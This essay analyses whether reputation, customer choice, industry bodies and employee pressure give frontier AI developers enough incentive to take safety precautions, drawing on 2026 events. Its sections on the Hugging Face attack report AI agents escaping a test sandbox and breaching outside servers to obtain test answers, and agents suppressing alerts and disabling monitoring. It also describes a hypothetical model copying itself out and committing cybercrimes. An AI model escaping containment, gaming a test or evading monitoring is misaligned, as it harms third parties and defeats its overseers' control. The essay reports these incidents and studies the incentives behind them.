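Suppose a chatbot subscription sells for $20 a month and costs a firm $15 to provide well or $10 to provide badly, and customers take a month to notice the difference. At a discount rate of 1 percent a month, the firm would gain $5 by cheating customers with the bad version and lose future profit worth $500. If competition pushed the price down to $15.04, the future profit would be worth only $4, and the firm would cheat.

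The profit margin therefore protects the customer, and it has to be larger when customers take longer to notice faults. In this example, a margin of 5 cents a month is enough if customers notice within a month, but the firm needs about 63 cents a month if they take a year.

Carl Shapiro showed in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983) how such margins can survive competition. Customers won't pay full price to a new firm they don't yet trust, so the firm has to sell good products at a loss at first and recover the loss through its later margin.

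Still, Trout reviews models in which reputation protects customers less as the number of competitors grows or their products become more alike. AI may be moving in that direction. Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that the average price businesses paid for a given amount of AI use fell 21 percent in one month. Costs have been falling too, so margins may have shrunk much less than prices.

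### Frequent faults and rare catastrophes

Klein and Leffler's customers always find out eventually. With accidents, the firm may get away with carelessness for decades, so the condition has to include how often accidents happen. A firm will pay for a precaution if:

n × f × V > c

Here n is the number of accidents the precaution prevents per year, f is the share of the firm's business that each accident would drive away for good, V is the value of the firm's future profits, and c is the precaution's yearly cost. The firm from the earlier examples, whose future profits are worth $900 billion, could take two precautions that each cost $2 billion a year. One prevents a fault that customers would see every month, and the other a catastrophe that would otherwise happen once in a thousand years.

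| | Monthly fault | Rare catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents prevented per year | 12 | 0.001 |
| Business lost each time | 0.1% | 100% |
| Expected loss per year without the precaution | $10.8 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Cost of the precaution per year | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| What the firm does | Pays for it | Skips it |

The firm fixes a fault that would drive away only one customer in a thousand, but skips the precaution against a catastrophe that would drive away all of them. If the catastrophe would do $5 trillion of damage, that precaution is worth $5 billion a year to society.

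Reputation also adds nothing to the threat of a lawsuit in the second case, because the owners would already lose their entire $900 billion in damages.

Customers would also have trouble telling the two kinds of firm apart. A firm that skips the second precaution has a 99 percent chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe, so its record would probably look as good as a careful rival's. Independent testers could help, as they do with cars. But car buyers care about crash ratings because their own safety is at stake, and AI customers would have less reason to care because much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

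### Where safety is part of the product

Much of what makes an AI model safe also makes it useful. A bank, for example, doesn't want an assistant that hallucinates, ignores instructions or leaks account details. It will usually discover such faults in a trial or soon afterwards, so developers need little outside pressure to work on them. Some of that work may also reduce larger dangers, since a model that reliably follows instructions is less likely to act against its operators' wishes.

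Trout expects market forces to do much more about accidents that hurt a firm's customers than about accidents that hurt other people. In 2025, Trout gave an example of a catastrophe for other people, in which a model copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes. At that stage, the model has no customers who could be disappointed.

Someone who wants to misuse a model, for example to get help with a virus, will prefer the developer with the weakest safeguards, and honest customers can find safeguards annoying too. Records of what users ask can help a developer catch misuse, but Anthropic irritated some users in August 2026 by warning that it had to keep data from its Fable model for 30 days. The Ukrainian news report *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* (Сизов, 2026) quotes Kharazian's view that the model's adoption was disappointing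 because of its price and the data-retention rules. Fable was expensive, so price may have mattered more than the rules.

### The race to the top

Amodei argues that one careful company can make safety profitable for its rivals too. In this account, when a company gains recruits, customers or good press from a responsible practice, its rivals notice what they are losing and copy the practice. They can also use any safety techniques the company publishes, and its published analyses of risk help outsiders judge the whole industry.

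This could solve part of the problem with rare catastrophes, because customers and recruits would react to a firm's precautions instead of waiting for an accident. They would have to recognize good precautions and care enough about them to choose a supplier or employer on that basis.

Amodei says the effect is strongest when the careful company is also the leader, but he concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. The strategy therefore reduces danger only if the benefits of the practices that spread outweigh the harm from everyone having less time.

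Safety frameworks are probably the best example of a practice that spread among AI developers. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. The timing is consistent with firms copying one another, but governments were also encouraging such policies. Britain had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023, and Google's framework appeared a few days before the Seoul summit. The nonprofit now called METR had also been recommending such policies to developers generally, so several firms may have taken the idea from the same source. The White House accord makes it just as hard to tell whether the use of embedded evaluators spread through imitation.

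The most direct evidence of imitation is Amodei's testimony. He says that after a few recruits tell a rival they chose Anthropic because of some practice, the rival almost always becomes much more interested in that practice. He is in a good position to know, but he has a strong motive to believe it because it is part of his case for building frontier AI. Internal records showing that a rival changed a practice because it was losing staff or customers would be much better evidence.

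Timing alone is also not enough to show that the safety frameworks are a race to the top, because by the same reasoning Anthropic's and OpenAI's clauses about careless rivals would count as a race to the bottom.

Firms also find it easiest to copy measures that are inexpensive and visible to outsiders, such as a framework or a team of evaluators. Anthropic's training delay is not that kind of measure, so a rival that matched it would support Amodei's theory more strongly.

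### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, Hugging Face reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the agents escaped from a testing environment that was supposed to be isolated, then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to reach Hugging Face's servers. *So This Is How AIs Attack*, from the analyst firm Futurum, explains that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test they were taking.

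The attack on Hugging Face involved tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI later found that its agents had breached four other services. In *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, Forlini (2026) describes a talk where OpenAI staff said the agents had worked together through message boards, with no humans involved. Nobody was hurt, and Amodei considers the economic damage minimal.

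Businesses pay for agents that keep trying when a task is hard. These agents were also doing that, and the trouble came from a quality close to this persistence.

Constantly monitoring agents' logs might have limited the attack, and it doesn't sound expensive, either. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called it a basic step and told Forlini he was not sure why any frontier lab wouldn't do it. Monitoring may be harder than he suggests, since OpenAI reported in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and turn monitoring off. But if Delangue is right, firms can neglect even cheap precautions when the people at risk are not their customers.

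### Whether anyone made OpenAI pay

Customers mostly stayed. The payments company Ramp tracks which AI developers its business customers pay. In July, 39.7 percent of them paid OpenAI and 43.5 percent paid Anthropic, according to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026). By October, Kharazian found, those shares had risen to 40.6 percent and 44.8 percent. Ramp's customers lean toward technology companies, but a separate August survey had similar results. According to Marshall's *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (2026), 53 of the 162 businesses that named a main platform for AI agents chose OpenAI's, more than chose any other.

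OpenAI's sales grew faster after the attack. The *Financial Times*, which the programmer Willison quotes, reported that annualized revenue had jumped 35 percent so far in the third quarter, and attributed the increase to the launch of GPT-5.6. OpenAI had named GPT-5.6 Sol as one of the models that attacked Hugging Face.

OpenAI's annualized revenue then stalled. It was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, and the quarter was running nearly 20 percent below the company's internal projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Safety fears probably don't explain this, because spending on AI among Ramp's customers rose only 1.65 percent in October, and OpenAI grew faster than Anthropic in one measure of usage spending. OpenAI might still have grown more without the attack, but any loss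 was too small to show up in these figures.

A few large customers could have done more. Kharazian estimates that 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, so a small number of buyers could threaten either company with serious losses without waiting for the public to act. An analyst interviewed by CIO Dive urged companies with important OpenAI partnerships to press OpenAI for details of the attack, but the analyst suggested this to help them defend their own systems, not to make OpenAI change how it tests models.

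The evidence on investors is less clear. OpenAI's November funding round valued it at $1.25 trillion, and *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that it had first sought $1.4 trillion. If the attack caused the whole shortfall, investors penalized OpenAI by $150 billion, which would be a powerful incentive. But AI stocks had fallen a month earlier, as Deutscher noted, on a report that OpenAI's revenue was much lower than people had believed, and that report explains the lower valuation at least as well as the attack does.

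The clean-up was cheap by comparison. OpenAI spent 3 million hours of chip time searching its logs. Experts told Forlini that this was worth between $4 million and $15 million. At $50 billion a year, OpenAI takes in $15 million in less than three hours. An engineer also said the company was deliberately slowing its research to improve security. That could cost far more, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how much the research slowed or for how long.

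State officials have tried hardest to impose consequences on OpenAI. In August, 15 state attorneys general ordered the company to preserve its records of the attack (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). In September, a public interest law group sued OpenAI for an injunction, arguing that "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making" was an unfair business practice (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

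California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He calls the company a public nuisance and wants a judge to order it to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found. Farrell (2026) reports in *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California* that the company was already facing suits in eight states over other alleged harms.

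Bonta's demand that OpenAI hand over its profits would directly target the incentive to test carelessly, because a firm gains nothing from careless testing if it must give up what it saved. A court would first have to work out how much money OpenAI made this way, which would be difficult. None of these cases had produced a payment by early December.

Customers hardly punished the developer for harming someone else, and the episode was a fair test of whether they would. It is poor evidence of how they would respond to a disaster, because the damage was small, a popular new model had just appeared, and there was no obviously safer supplier to switch to. Anthropic searched its own records after the attack and found three incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems.

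### When one firm's accident hurts the others

If customers and voters can't tell AI developers apart, an accident at one will damage them all. Trout says firms take too little care partly because the reputational harm from an AI version of Three Mile Island would be spread across the industry. Each firm would like the others to protect the industry's reputation, just as it would like them to do the safety research.

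Suppose five firms are each worth $900 billion, and a catastrophe at one would destroy it and cut the value of each of the other four by a fifth. Preventing a one-in-a-thousand annual chance of that catastrophe is worth $900 million a year to the firm and $180 million to each of its rivals. Together they would pay up to $1.62 billion, which is more than the firm would pay alone but still less than the $2 billion cost of the precaution in the earlier example.

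American nuclear operators acted on this kind of shared interest. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released little radiation, but utilities feared that another accident would destroy their industry. By the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. The sociologist Joseph Rees titled his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*.

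The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends teams of inspectors, including staff from other utilities, to each nuclear plant about every two years and grades what they find. It cannot shut a plant or fine its owner. It keeps the grades from the public but shows them to the chief executives of all the utilities, so a manager with a badly run plant has to face the people whose businesses it endangers. The grades also affect what the owner pays for insurance.

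At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, peer pressure from INPO worked much better after the government closed the plant. INPO had criticized the plant privately for years without much success. In 1987 the federal regulator shut it down after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that senior management was at fault, and the company's top executives soon left.

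The nearest equivalent in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum funds research and publishes guidance on safety practices, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats, weaknesses in their models and dangerous capabilities. It has no known power to inspect, grade or penalize its members.

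Its members also have more to hide from one another. Most American utilities in 1979 had local monopolies, so a utility could teach another how to run a reactor without losing customers. A frontier firm that opened its training runs to a rival's engineers might lose its lead. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that three days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face, AI executives were publicly demanding more details. Nuclear operators, by contrast, routinely report their mishaps to INPO, which passes the lessons on to every other plant.

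The Forum could copy some of this without exposing trade secrets. Independent inspectors could grade each developer and share the results with the boards of all the others. But developers would need a reason to stay if their grades were embarrassing. An AI company can leave the Forum and operate as before, whereas a utility that left INPO would have trouble insuring its reactors.

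## Employees and the competition for safety-minded researchers

Employees are better placed than customers to notice when a frontier firm takes risks with other people's lives. They see test results, launch schedules and internal warnings that may never become public. The best researchers are also scarce, so a firm that drives them away may struggle to replace them.

### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that when an organization gets worse, its members can either leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Managers can ignore a complaint more easily when they know the person making it will never leave, so voice works best when combined with a threat of exit.

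Researchers in California can credibly threaten to leave for a rival. State law voids most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor, so they can move almost at once, though they must still keep their old employer's secrets. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where courts will enforce reasonable noncompete clauses, and it has reportedly used some that last up to a year. Fortune (2025) reported that AI companies were trying to keep their best researchers with strict noncompetes as well as very high pay.

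An organization can also face less pressure to improve when its critics leave. Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's railways served their customers badly even though trucks competed with them. The customers who cared most about service switched to trucks, so the railways lost their loudest critics, and public money covered the railways' financial losses. A frontier firm with generous investors could similarly lose its most worried researchers and carry on with a staff less likely to object.

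### What caution saves in wages

People who care about safety will usually want more money to work for a firm they consider reckless. A careful firm saves this premium, so caution pays for itself if:

p × n > c

- p is the extra pay each of these employees would demand from a reckless firm per year.
- n is the number of employees who would demand it.
- c is the yearly cost of the precautions that would satisfy them.

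Suppose 2,000 of a firm's employees would each demand an extra $500,000 a year if the firm were less cautious. Caution then saves the firm $1 billion a year, easily enough to pay for a $50 million team of outside evaluators. But by Gan's figures, a one-month delay costs a $900 billion lab about $25 billion, so $1 billion would cover little more than a day. If each of the 5,300 people who worked at Anthropic in September demanded another $1 million, the total would cover less than a week. Covering a month would take about $4.7 million per person.

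This calculation assumes that the firm can always keep its staff by paying them more. Some people will leave no matter what the firm offers, and then it loses time as well as money. If losing a team would set the firm back by two weeks, it would cost the firm more than $11 billion by the same figures, far more than any plausible raise for the team. A threat to leave can therefore achieve much more than a demand for higher pay. But the firm will still refuse a six-week delay if losing the team would set it back only two weeks, unless the team would also speed up a rival by joining it.

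This competition for staff is part of Amodei's race to the top, in which rivals copy a practice after losing recruits over it. Amodei encourages this copying by asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Copying is plausible for evaluators, published research and other practices that cost less than the recruits are worth. By the calculation above, copying should work much less well for delays.

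### Google's drone contract

Employee pressure in AI had its best-known success at Google. In 2017 the company agreed to help the Defense Department analyze drone footage under Project Maven. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter in April 2018 asking Google to withdraw, and about a dozen people resigned. In June the company said it would not renew the contract. It then published AI principles in which it promised not to build weapons.

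Giving in to the employees cost Google little. Internal emails reportedly suggested that the work might eventually bring in $250 million a year, less than Google's revenue for one day in 2018. Other contractors continued the project, and in February 2025 Google removed the promise about weapons from its principles. The employees changed what their own company did for several years, but they probably had much less effect on what the Defense Department could do.

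### The week OpenAI's staff defeated its board

In November 2023, OpenAI's employees showed how powerful a threat to leave can be. The nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within three days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Microsoft had offered to hire them all. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman returned five days after his removal, following pressure from employees and investors.

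The employees' threat to leave OpenAI worked because nearly all of them made it at once and had jobs available elsewhere. The directors could have kept formal control of the company, but almost no staff would have remained to run it.

The staff response to Altman's dismissal from OpenAI counts against the idea that employees make firms more careful. The board existed to put the mission ahead of profit, and staff used their power to overrule it. The directors never publicly tied the dismissal to a particular safety dispute, so the employees may have thought they were correcting a bad decision. Many also liked Altman or feared that the company would collapse. But they had a lot of money at stake too, because the crisis threatened a planned sale of employee shares that valued the company at more than $80 billion.

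The people who worried most about long-term risk had much less success over the following year. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team's work on controlling AI much smarter than people, left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team that month. In a public post, Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* cites a later Fortune report that the team never received what it was promised. In October, OpenAI disbanded the group that advised it on readiness for AGI, after the group's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned.

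### The right to warn

Departing employees know a lot about a firm's risks and no longer need to please their managers, so the firm has a strong reason to keep them quiet. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking people who left to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize it. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, had expected to give up about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth.

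OpenAI dropped the terms within days of the report and released most former employees from promises they had already made. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to take back shares. This was a clear victory, though OpenAI had to give up very little.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to do four things:

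- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risk
- create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organization
- support open criticism
- promise not to punish people who go public after other channels have failed

The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report crimes, but that much of what worried them was legal. All four who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

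The letter did not bind any company, but it helped bring the subject to lawmakers' attention, and California's SB 53 later included whistleblower protections. Other forms of pressure are harder to ban. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained more say over what its researchers could publish, and described a "chilling effect" on research about the dangers of AGI.

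### The letter of July 2026

Two years later, a petition drew many more signatures. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies backed *Pacing the Frontier*, which Axios described as urging Washington to support an international system for slowing AI development. The signatories later numbered more than 1,300 and included senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026).

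The signatories wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down alone, so they directed their appeal to the government. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. An employee takes little risk by signing a petition that the chief executive likes, and the company gives up nothing unless the government acts.

Still, the petition is good evidence that concern about speed reaches well beyond safety teams and outside critics. Employees may also have a way around the race that companies do not. If researchers at every leading American firm refused together to start a new training run, none of those firms would lose ground to the others. American antitrust law exempts much ordinary union activity, but it is unclear whether the exemption would cover a strike over the speed of research. Such a strike would also be very difficult to organize, and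 foreign developers would keep working.

### Resignations at Anthropic and OpenAI

Jacob Coxon took a personal risk when he announced in September 2026 that he was leaving the AI industry, after three years on training research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first". He thought OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon also did not think private companies should make decisions about such powerful AI alone.

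Coxon had joined Anthropic earlier that year because of its reputation for safety, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026). His resignation shows a drawback of recruiting on that reputation, since people who came for the mission have more reason to leave if they lose faith in it. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards, had already resigned in February with a letter warning that the world was in peril, and Joe Benton had left the safety team in August.

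Two Anthropic employees then publicly supported parts of what Coxon had written. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, though he considered the risk from current models low. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that at AI companies, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." If Marks is right, replacing complacent managers with worried ones would change little. He thinks the companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

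Coxon's post had a large effect on public debate. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, describe a surge of attention to AI risk in the following days, which grew as company leaders called for a slowdown. The post's effect on what Anthropic did is much harder to show. Amodei called for pacing the same month, but he gave other reasons, including the attack on Hugging Face. The post did not deter investors, since Anthropic completed its record share sale ten weeks later.

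David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned from the company and wrote in *The Atlantic* on 3 October that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he wanted frontier firms to take the same care as nuclear plant operators and thought OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for it.

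Robinson mainly criticized OpenAI's practice of releasing models, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He argued that this method guarantees occasional failures, which get bigger as the models become more capable (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026)). The objection is strong when a single failure could be catastrophic, since a firm can learn from a catastrophe only after it has happened. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

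### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the same time, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company and the researchers give very different accounts of why.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company has not publicly said what each of them did.

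The researchers deny mishandling anything. Korbak says the company told him it objected to how he had communicated with METR, the nonprofit OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He says talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that advanced models can still be monitored. The three say he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

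Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the policies said. A company that lets evaluators in still has good reason to control its secrets, because a careless disclosure could help a competitor or an attacker. OpenAI also named METR as one of its embedded assessors a month later, so it had not rejected outside scrutiny altogether. But a firm that wanted to keep unwelcome information from an evaluator could also cite confidentiality.

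Other employees may become more cautious even if the dismissals were justified. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that the three fired researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety committees that the company's communications about the case had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". Evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look. But employees who are unsure what the three did wrong cannot know how to avoid doing the same, and their safest response is to tell evaluators less.

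### Who moves where

If researchers prefer careful employers, Anthropic should find it easier to hire and keep them. The available figures fit that prediction, though they do not prove it:

| Company | Staff still there two years after joining | People hired for each one who left |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 |
| Meta | 64% | 3 |

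The first column comes from the investment firm SignalFire and covers people hired between 2021 and early 2023 (TechRepublic, *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*). SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and nearly 11 times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic. The second column comes from the data company Zeki, as reported by Fortune (2026), and covers researchers and advanced engineers. DeepMind's figure is for the third quarter of 2026 and the others are for 2025. Of the people who left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, a quarter went to Anthropic and 21 percent to Meta.

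Hires per departure are a poor measure of loyalty. Two companies with 100 researchers each might both lose 10 in a year. If one hires 220 people and the other hires 20, their ratios are 22 and 2, even though they lost the same share of their staff. Anthropic has been growing very fast, which would raise its ratio whatever its employees thought of its safety work. SignalFire's researchers also expected people to move toward a fashionable young company, though the size of the shift surprised them. DeepMind kept almost as large a share of its new staff as Anthropic did.

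Anthropic kept its employees even though Amodei refused to match Meta's enormous salary offers. This looks like the wage mechanism, in which employees accept less money to stay at a company they believe in, but some may have stayed because they expected their shares to gain value. The company's value has risen about 29-fold since early 2025, so an employee who then held $1 million of its shares would now have about $29 million, ignoring dilution.

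Well-known researchers have moved between companies in different directions and for many reasons. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reported that Google lost John Jumper, a Nobel laureate, to Anthropic and Noam Shazeer to OpenAI within a month. Lilian Weng, who once led safety work at OpenAI, left the start-up Thinking Machines, saying that being a co-founder had harmed her health. She was reportedly returning to OpenAI to work on AI that improves itself. A survey asking researchers how much pay they would give up to work for a more careful company would be much better evidence than these moves.

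### What weakens employees' power

Shares give employees a reason to want their firm to win. By Gan's figures, a one-month delay lowers a lab's value by almost 3 percent. An employee with $5 million in shares would lose about $140,000, which many might accept for a precaution they believed in. If the firm dropped out of the race, however, that employee could lose most of the $5 million, and employees who resign usually give up their unvested shares. This pressure may ease at Anthropic now that it is listed, because employees who sell their shares once any restrictions expire will have less to lose by speaking out. Holding shares can also help a dissenter, because colleagues may take someone who argues against their own financial interest more seriously.

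Resignations also change who remains. Suppose 40 of a firm's 100 researchers are seriously worried about catastrophe and half of those 40 leave. If only one in five of their replacements is worried, the firm will have 24 worried researchers instead of 40. The next internal letter will get fewer signatures, and managers may wrongly conclude that the problem has been solved. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, describes how this traps many safety researchers, who feel that less conscientious people will replace them if they stop but that they may take part in enormous harm if they continue.

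Firms may also come to need fewer employees. Axios reported that by June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of Anthropic's internal code. If AI systems could also do most of the research, a mass resignation might delay the next model by days instead of months, and the AI systems would not quit unless their developer had given them a way to refuse. Employees' threats to resign would then carry the least weight at the most dangerous stage of the race.

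SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026) found that predictions of AI wiping out engineering jobs had not come true over the previous 15 months. In the short run, automation might even give a few researchers more bargaining power, because one who directs thousands of AI agents would be very expensive to lose. But a firm could more easily keep a small group of highly paid researchers happy than a staff of thousands.

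### Whether worried researchers should leave

Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent modern AI and chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, argues in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) that safety-minded researchers should leave these companies now. He thinks the companies' safety work is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejects the claim that a company must win the race because only it will behave morally.

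Bengio wants safety-minded researchers to join organizations such as LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build AI that stays under human control. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. He is therefore recruiting as well as giving advice, though he does not answer to shareholders. He admits that there are real reasons to stay at a frontier firm, since researchers there have far more information and resources than the public does.

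Safety-minded researchers at AI companies can study dangerous models before anyone else and develop safety methods that other companies may adopt. Their warnings can also attract more attention than the same warnings from outside academics. Hubinger's estimate made headlines largely because he still worked at Anthropic.

Whether a safety researcher does more good by leaving a firm depends largely on how easily the firm could replace them. Suppose a researcher does work worth 100 points a year inside the firm and could do work worth 50 outside, where computing power and unreleased models are harder to obtain. If the replacement would be 80 percent as good, leaving loses 20 points of work inside the firm and gains 50 outside. If the replacement would be only 20 percent as good, leaving loses 80 points and gains 50. By this reckoning, the researchers who should leave are those the firm could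 replace most easily, so their departure would put little pressure on it. A mass departure might put more pressure on the firm, because it would run out of good replacements.

Leaving has a different effect when the employee works on making models more capable. Coxon worked on pretraining, so by leaving the industry he slowed development slightly without taking anyone away from safety work. If Bengio's appeal persuades mainly safety researchers, the companies could become less careful without slowing down. The appeal would do more to slow the race if it persuaded the people who train the models.

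Benton chose a middle option by leaving for METR. He thinks governments will not be willing to slow AI down as long as only the companies can see what is happening at the frontier. METR's embedded evaluators see much of what employees see without depending on the company for their pay, but there are very few such jobs.

Hirschman observed a similar argument for staying in organizations that do great harm to the public. Their worried members suffer from that harm whether or not they leave, and the worse the organization behaves, the more they feel they must stay to prevent something worse. He was thinking of American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign. Their colleagues got used to their objections and could predict them, and by staying the officials gave up their best means of influence, the threat to resign in protest.

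Coxon described a similar mood at the AI companies in an interview with *TIME* that Bengio quotes. He said many of his colleagues had accepted that the race would happen and were concentrating on making their own part of it safe. These employees may do useful technical work, but they put little pressure on their employers. Those who stay could keep more influence by deciding in advance what would make them resign and telling their managers.
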